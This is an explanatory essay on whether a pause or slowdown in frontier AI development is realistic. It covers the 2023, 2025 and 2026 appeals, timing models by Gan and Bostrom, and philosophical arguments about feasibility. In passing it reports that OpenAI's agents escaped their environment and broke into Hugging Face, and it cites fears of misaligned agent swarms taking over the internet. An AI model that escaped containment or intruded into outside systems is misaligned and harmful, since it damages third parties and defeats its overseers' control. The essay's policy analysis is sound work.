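# Is a Temporary Pause in AI Research Realistic?

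## What a temporary pause would stop, and who has asked for one

A temporary pause in AI research, or moratorium, is a stop to a defined kind of AI development for a limited time or until a stated condition holds. Proposals rarely cover all AI research. Most cover only frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and leave out the much larger body of work on narrower systems and on products that use existing models. Since March 2023, tens of thousands of people have signed public appeals for such a pause. In 2026, the heads and chief scientists of some companies that build frontier models began asking for at least a slower pace. A common reply is that a pause might be sensible but that people, companies and states could not bring themselves to make one. Whether that is true depends a good deal on exactly what would stop.

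### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. In the first stage, the network predicts the next fragment of text, or token, across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions slightly. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks such as fixing code. These later stages turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that works through a long task with little supervision.

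Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. For the first stage, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sums of that size take thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which is why few organisations can do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, other American companies such as Meta compete with them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not far behind. Compute is easier to count than capability, but it is only a rough stand-in for it, since better algorithms get more out of the same arithmetic.

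In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro divide the work of building a model, apart from the training run, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude could also match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was still much worse than they were at choosing which goals to pursue.

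If that last gap closes, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. Clark and Favaro wrote that the full version had not arrived and was not inevitable, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in their essay alongside sincere belief. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process had started across the industry. This matters for the design of a pause because a limit on giant training runs would not, by itself, stop a company from setting thousands of AI agents to work on better algorithms.

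### Stopping, slowing and promising to stop

Unlike a pause, a slowdown, which its recent advocates call pacing, lets development continue at a deliberately reduced rate. Anthropic has adopted a small slowdown, in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and it may lengthen the delay over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay applies only to that use of the model, and the company's other work continues.

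A halt is a stop with no planned end date. A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if a stated danger sign appears or a safeguard is missing. Amodei (2026) made a loose promise of this sort in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay does not specify what evidence would change the company's mind, so an outsider could hardly hold it to this promise.

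Any of these steps can be unilateral, taken by one developer or state alone, or coordinated, taken by several under a common rule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a unilateral pause on parts of its frontier development, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

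The choice of word often marks a real disagreement. Amodei wants a slowdown and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland argued for starting with something close to a unilateral pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed set on racing, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

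### The 2023 letter: six months

The first appeal to reach a wide public came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading model. The signers called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

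The letter also called on the labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. Outsiders would audit these protocols, which should make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. Nine days after the letter's date, its organisers at the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which stressed that the demand was narrow and did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

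Parts of the demand were still vague. It did not specify how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had published neither the model's size nor its training compute, so an outsider could not have said which training runs exceeded the limit. The FAQ uses "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test. Six months was a minimum, and the signers did not say whether a lab could resume in the seventh month if the protocols were unfinished.

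Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Why They're Worried*, by the MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec (2023), put the number at over 50,000 less than two months after the letter was published, but the letter's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The gap may come from vetting, since the Future of Life Institute verifies email addresses, removes duplicates and has staff review the names it publishes.

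The students Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers in person. Almost none of those who responded had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Some wanted to make it easier for developers to justify being cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The students acknowledge that their sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that many people asking for a pause doubted it could happen. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely partly because companies didn't trust their rivals to stop too.

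### The 2025 statement: two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the same institute released a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

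The signers came from a wider range of backgrounds than in 2023. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 800 people had signed at release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signers later the same day. A Center for AI Safety newsletter later reported more than 50,000. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website showed 134,015.

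Signers disagreed about what the statement called for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI risk, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signer, in an article for Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text allows both readings. A stop that ends when stated conditions are met is a pause, but it becomes a halt in practice if nobody can ever show that they have been met. The statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough.

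The 2023 letter was aimed at training above a certain level, while the 2025 statement was aimed at a result, superintelligence. A company could keep training stronger models and maintain that none of them was superintelligence, so a working prohibition would need a line drawn somewhere short of it.

### "Pacing the Frontier": the means to slow down

The third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means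 and the rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The open letter asks for the ability to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown now. It does not use the word "pause", although less than eight weeks earlier Clark and Favaro had written that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, a passage that Scientific American quoted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the milder wording was deliberate and sensible because it let people sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Signers' comments show that their views did differ. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought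 it negligent to have no plan for it. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called the statement soft-pedalling.

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The statement's own page showed 1,171 signers on 29 July, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signers are a small share of the workforce. One estimate reproduced by Mowshowitz, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, is 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. The seniority of some signers,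 who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, partly makes up for these small shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September two of the most senior signers went further than the text they had signed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this did not mean halting training.

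| Appeal | What would stop | Who would have to stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, by government moratorium if they did not act quickly | At least six months | The passing of time; no test for resuming |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated; a prohibition implies everyone | No fixed length | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
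| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; the request is for tools to slow automated AI development | Nobody yet; the request is to the US government | Not stated | Not stated |

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", which are two separate judgements. Many of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed thought that slowing down was desirable but that a six-month pause was unlikely. Someone could also think that a pause would be easy to arrange but a mistake. Even a treaty signed by every government would achieve little if one of them could go on training models in secret. Judging a pause therefore requires evidence on three questions: whether the time gained would reduce the dangers enough to outweigh the drawbacks of delay, whether the companies and states that matter could agree to a pause, and whether they could keep to the agreement.

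## The reasons for pausing and the reasons against

A pause would delay any benefits from the next generation of AI, so the case for one depends on what people could do with the time. Advocates of a pause usually mention safety research first. They also worry that AI research is about to speed up sharply, that governments and the public can't keep pace, and that some mistakes with AI would be permanent.

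### What the extra time would be for

The safety argument has three premises: making a more powerful AI system safe takes research, which takes time; capabilities are improving faster than that research; and a capable enough system that doesn't do what its developers intend could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. The conclusion is that developers should hold capabilities back until safety work catches up. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, criticizes people who admit that humanity might have to slow down to survive, yet still reject slowing down. He writes that they are in effect saying that, if it does have to, "our plan is to die". In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI made a similar argument in a letter on the website of the New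 York State Assembly (2026), asking the labs to pace development together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought models had become a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. He wrote that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

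All of this assumes that research makes AI safer at a decent rate, and nobody has measured that rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much depends on it by modelling a lab that takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, following the AI Futures Project's judgement. A regulator wants to hold the danger to roughly 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. To meet that risk limit, safety research must cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57, which means halving it almost six times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17 months.

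That fits within the 30 months the two promises allow (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is somewhat more productive than that, the lab can stop capability work, put everything into safety, and then retrace its original path using a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. Even at the lowest productivity at which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The inputs are guesses, so the 8% is not a forecast. But the model shows that a one-year pause could be very valuable or nearly useless depending on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

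Automated AI research makes the question more urgent, since new models would arrive faster but people might not get faster at understanding them. Developers would have less time between noticing a fault and facing a stronger model with the same fault, so they should slow this kind of work before it gets out of control. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave this reason, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

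That is one executive's fear, and the actual break-in did little harm. But it is hard to say how much warning there would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that assumes researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. It concludes that limits should be conservative and that development has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system.

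Other advocates are mainly concerned with society outside the laboratories. New capabilities change what criminals, employers and armies can do, and these advocates argue that developers should give laws and defences time to adjust. Altman said on a podcast in July that OpenAI might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden", Axios reported. Amodei adds that the public should have a say in how the technology is used, which also takes time.

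*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early but considers the objection that only alignment needs work now. If superintelligence turns out badly misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems. But many of the problems come before superintelligence does. Dawn Song of Meta, another signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, pointed out that AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Somebody will also already control an aligned superintelligence by the time it can give advice.

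The last argument for pausing is that people can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't recover from extinction. It therefore makes sense to wait while the evidence is unclear, or at least to have the means of stopping ready, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". The weakness is that waiting has permanent effects too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. He responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, though over a longer period.

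### What a year of delay costs

The benefits that a pause would delay could be very large. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year pause would mean a year's worth of avoidable deaths.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year pause would then result in 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. But if the extra year made AI less likely to kill everyone, each percentage point off that chance would save 82 million people alive today, on average. The pause would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance by 60/82, or 0.73 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.27%.

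| Assumption (illustrative) | Cut in the chance of everyone's death needed to justify a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.73 percentage points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and extinction also costs one future life for each present one | 0.37 points |
| The same, with ten future lives for each present one | 0.07 points |

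The pause could also achieve less than hoped. If a year of safety work lowered the chance of everyone's death by only 0.2 percentage points, it would save about 16 million people alive today, on average. Under the first assumption, the pause would then lose 44 million more lives than it saved. It would save more lives than it lost only if AI would have prevented fewer than about 16 million of the year's deaths, perhaps because new treatments take years to get through trials and reach poor countries.

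Counting future generations greatly reduces how much a pause must lower AI risk to be worthwhile, but not to zero. During a pause humanity would still be exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and safe superintelligence might reduce those dangers. Carlsmith puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.1% a year. If AI would remove that risk entirely, then even someone who cared only about humanity's long-run survival would want the pause to cut the danger from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve between 0.1 and 1 point a year, for several years at least, if the starting risk is moderately high. This estimate is a judgement, but someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% would need to be very pessimistic about safety research to think a well-run year of it couldn't cut the risk by 0.1 points.

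If the risk is 1%, a one-year pause would have to remove most of it to save more people alive today than would die because of the delay. Carlsmith criticises pause advocates who say that even a 1% risk justifies stopping while ignoring how fast the risk would fall.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to persuade people to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. In the 2026 paper, he asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence if the only aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives. He deliberately leaves out future generations. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

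The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is x, launching is better when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33%.

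The next version allows waiting. Each year of delay, some people die, and each year safety research shrinks the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion. The best moment to launch is when one more month of waiting would cost as much expected life through ordinary deaths as it would gain through safety. Bostrom's formula for the wait in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is how fast the risk shrinks. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

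| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favour a short delay when the risk is moderate or safety research is quick. Very fast research is soon complete, and useless research gives no reason to wait. The long delays come when the risk is high and research is slow but steady. Gan's regulator sets a fixed limit on danger, so weaker safety research means a longer delay. Bostrom accepts risk in exchange for a large enough benefit, so in his calculation, weak enough research means giving up on waiting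 and launching.

Some of Bostrom's short waits depend on assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it is more than three times the real rate of 0.73%, because most people now alive are fairly young. For a delay of a few years, the real rate is the better one to use. Using 0.73% in the same formula lengthens the table's eight-month wait to nearly twelve years. That is an overestimate, since the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but the true answer for that case is clearly much longer than eight months.

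The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole calculation. He argues that it leaves out future people and doesn't reflect what most people want, since they would refuse to trade a substantial chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, because he thinks a step this large should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom is appalled that immediate launch can come out best at a 95% risk, though in the basic model that happens only if waiting achieves nothing.

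Bostrom partly concedes the first point, writing that an all-things-considered choice of date would have to account for other important factors. A 2003 paper of his showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lower extinction risk. But counting the long run doesn't always favour great caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier timing model, took the view of humanity as a whole, and its author was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

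### Whether to pause now or later

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that safety work needs the newest models. Researchers learn by testing methods on real systems, and a pause would leave them with older systems that may lack the faults that matter. A commenter replied that this attacked a straw man, and quoted another participant in the debate, who thought a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up rules that would reduce the risk afterwards.

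A more direct reply to Belrose is that researchers could learn a lot from existing models. In 2023 the blog Planned Obsolescence called the period after GPT-4 a golden age for alignment research and expected five years of work on existing models to bring a lot of progress. Amodei disagrees about 2023, but his description of the 2026 models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" supports the same reply for a pause today. Belrose's objection has therefore weakened as the models have become more capable. It also assumes a broader pause than most advocates want. Carlsmith, for example, thinks the main purpose of holding capabilities back should be alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work.

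Still, Belrose's point affects when a pause should happen. Bostrom builds it into a longer model, in which safety research speeds up for a while once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and researchers can test the actual system before its release. In one scenario, AGI is five years off and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years. The best pause before release is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, about nine months if it is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If developers could also speed up the stage before AGI, the best plan at a 20% risk would be to get AGI immediately, spend 1.3 years making it safe, and release it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

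The lengths 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur across the eight scenarios because Bostrom assumes that safety research slows down at those points. The more general idea, that a month of testing the finished system is worth more than a month of guessing about it, doesn't depend on those numbers.

If the world will accept only one pause, that is a reason to save it for later. The researcher Tom Davidson has thought of pausing as a limited resource to use at the best moment. He hesitates to say "pause now", but supports efforts to bring a pause closer. Bostrom warns that an early pause without visible benefits could make people less willing to pause again. The 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence similarly argued that the most important pause is the one just before a model that could make humans obsolete, and that an earlier pause is valuable mainly as preparation for it.

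It is hard to know when that moment has come. If the drafters of the proposed treaty are right that nobody can predict dangerous abilities, then a plan to stop at the last safe point could easily miss it. Gan shows that a late pause can't undo the danger people faced before it started. Carlsmith mentions another reason to pause early. Biological weapons may become easier to make as AI improves, which would make waiting later more dangerous than waiting now.

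### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, has argued that a short pause may last longer than planned. In a thread that a reader quoted beneath the Planned Obsolescence post, he predicted that people would keep extending a ban on large training runs for fear that ending it might lead to a sudden jump in capability. Something similar happened with nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out.

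Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen without anyone choosing it. People tend to weigh immediate drawbacks much more heavily than distant ones, so they could postpone the launch each time its date arrives. Or the people in charge may never be very old or very ill, so each generation of leaders would gain by waiting a few decades. Bostrom expects competition to break such a cycle in most cases, but not where a single dominant power or an international body decides when AI may proceed.

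The worry that a pause could become permanent is much stronger for some pauses than for others. If one company stops because it is ahead, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A worldwide ban with tight enforcement has no such limit. A fixed end date would help, but the pause might then end before the safety work was done. Ending the pause only when a safety test is passed avoids that problem, but a test that requires proof of harmlessness could make the ban permanent, as could the conditions in the 2025 statement.

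Carlsmith prefers a series of checks to a single pause. Developers would have to meet a standard before each new stage, and regulators could adjust the standard if, for example, an unapproved project elsewhere was catching up. This makes a permanent stop less likely, but somebody still has to write the standards, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could specify sensible ones precisely enough. The worry that a pause would become permanent is also in some tension with the claim that a pause could never hold, although each could be true of a different pause.

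### Who would gain from a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has benefits, and that people can build it safely. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies didn't, the world would face much the same dangers a little later, and China's government would hold the most powerful systems.

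How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts and who joins it. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By those estimates, the United States could pause alone for some months without falling behind, but not for several years. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself, but he notes that the leading developer is also only a few months ahead of its competitors. If China stopped too, the objection would be much weaker, provided each side could tell that the other had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

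Enforcing a pause has its own dangers. A national ban that exempts the armed forces could push AI work out of civilian companies and into secret military programmes. A worldwide ban might need an authority strong enough to be a threat itself. Carlsmith, who supports building the capacity to stop AI development, is most worried that international restraint would concentrate power or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments.

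A pause can also suit the companies that ask for one. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of pausing, a blogger remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that it would be convenient for competitors to stop while Anthropic had billions of dollars coming in. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter could instead have hurt the leader at the time, OpenAI. Planned Obsolescence observed that OpenAI may have been the only lab able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so the others could have used the pause to catch up. These competitive effects are a reason to design a rule that burdens every developer, but they aren't evidence about whether more time would make AI safer.

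Amodei's first two reasons could also count against the slowdown he wants, since a slowdown also delays cures and might reduce America's lead. He thinks developers can gain extra time for safety work without giving up that lead if they coordinate. The treaty's drafters think even a five-year pause might not be long enough, though it might reduce the risk substantially.

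## What it means to say that people could not choose a pause

People who think a pause is hopeless often say that humans can't restrain themselves. That statement combines at least five claims about different people. Different evidence bears on each claim, and some could be true while others are false.

### Five claims in one

The most common claim is that incentives prevent a pause. A company that stops loses customers, staff and investors to companies that don't, so all of them carry on even if all would prefer a general stop. Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would rather everyone stopped than no one did. If that is the whole problem, companies should welcome a rule that also binds their rivals and that outsiders can check. If a company rejected such a rule, that would show it had another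 reason to carry on. A company that stopped alone for many months and lost nothing would also count against the claim. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is a weak test because it covered only parts of the company's frontier work.

One psychological claim is that people discount distant or unfamiliar dangers and find good reasons for doing what they already want to do. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that people with a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to deliver artificial general intelligence would not let researchers or ethicists get in the way. *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) recounts that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The claim would gain support if people's estimates of the danger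 dropped after they took shares in an AI company. Evidence against it would include people with a great deal to gain giving up money or a technical lead because of the danger. Public warnings from executives are weaker evidence, since executives give up much less by issuing a warning than by stopping.

Others blame institutions, which they describe as too slow or as captured by the industry. A slow government passes all rules late, while a captured one delays only those that companies oppose. Comparing how long a government takes to pass measures the industry requests and measures it opposes could help distinguish the two. A government might also understand the danger and be able to act quickly, but prefer not to. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, which gives politicians their own reason to keep development going.

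The fourth claim is that no body exists that could make the choice. Nobody decides for humanity, but a pause needs only the agreement of those who can build frontier models or stop others from building them, and few organisations can train one. The claim would look strong if every government and company with power over part of the work wanted a pause and still couldn't arrange it, but weak if a small group could arrange one and hadn't.

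Finally, some people believe that any technology that can be built will be built. Evidence against this would be a valuable technology that people knew how to make but didn't build for decades. Even if the belief is true, it doesn't rule out a temporary pause, which would only change when the technology is built.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Most moral philosophers accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if companies really can't stop, it makes no sense to blame them for carrying on. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that mere unwillingness, however deep, doesn't cancel a duty in this way. By his definition, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. He imagines a man called Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself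 to dispose of it properly. Bill would succeed if he tried, so his selfishness doesn't release him from the duty. The same is true of each person in a queue of equally selfish people behind him, even if the queue contains the whole human race.

By this definition, an AI company can stop its own training runs, since they would stop if its board gave the order and stood by it. But it can't bring about a worldwide pause, because its rivals could carry on however hard it tried to stop them. An executive who says "we can't pause" may mean either kind of pause, but the claim is often true only of the worldwide one.

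Estlund accepts that some failures are excusable. Someone terrified of heights may not be to blame for failing to cross a glass bridge to save a life, even though crossing was the right thing to do. The excuse looks much weaker if the same person would have crossed to save a cat. A company's excuse is similarly weak if it delays a product for commercial reasons but says competition makes it impossible to delay one for safety.

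Other philosophers have attacked this argument. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, objects that Bill seems unlikely to act rather than unable to will the action, and that the best examples of real inability are phobias, which Estlund sets aside. He adds that people who can't form an intention to do something can't do it intentionally either. Nicholas Southwood also thinks the argument fails, but that it suggests another defence of the same conclusion. David Wiens challenged the argument too, and Estlund (2015) responded in *Reply to Wiens*. These objections do little to show that AI companies are unable to pause. Their reluctance to lose market share is more like Bill's selfishness than a phobia, and even Gilabert thinks that selfishness makes an action hard or unlikely, not impossible.

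A more important limit is that Estlund's argument defends principles of justice, while a pause is an institutional proposal. He writes that such a proposal is "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. So although companies can't escape a duty to stop by predicting that they won't, it doesn't follow that a government should call a pause it expects them to break.

### Feasibility as a matter of degree

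Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), propose a categorical test of whether particular agents could bring about an outcome at all, and a comparative test of how feasible it is relative to the alternatives. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, explains that on their account only hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. Economic conditions, institutions and culture are soft constraints, which make an outcome less likely but which people can overcome. Other people's motives are also soft constraints, but an agent's own motives are not constraints of either kind. A company can therefore cite its rivals' ambition as an obstacle to a pause, but not its own.

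People are physically able to leave chips switched off, so when Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he can mean at most that it is very unlikely. How unlikely depends on who is trying to bring it about. Silva gives the example of American health care, where volunteers campaigning for reform need a great deal of time and money to change politicians' minds, but a senator who wants a bill to pass only has to vote for it. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company could spend years campaigning for a pause, while the heads of the few leading companies, or the presidents of the United States and China, would need much less effort to bring one about.

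The odds also change over time. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today but could learn. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for could likewise raise the odds of a slowdown. But delay can also make a pause less feasible. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, more organisations will be able to build one, so more will have to agree to stop.

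Wiens, whose criticism Silva discusses, points out that money, political support and motivation are limited, so people can't achieve every goal that looks achievable on its own. Silva replies that limited resources don't make every political obstacle impossible to overcome. But Wiens's point matters to a government choosing a policy, because effort that goes into a pause can't go into anything else.

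### Professor Procrastinate

Poor odds aren't always a reason to give up. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt. You should obviously draw a card, because you lose nothing by trying. But an attempt at a pause might do a lot of harm. If careful companies stopped and careless ones secretly carried on, the careless ones would gain ground, and the public might be less willing to try again.

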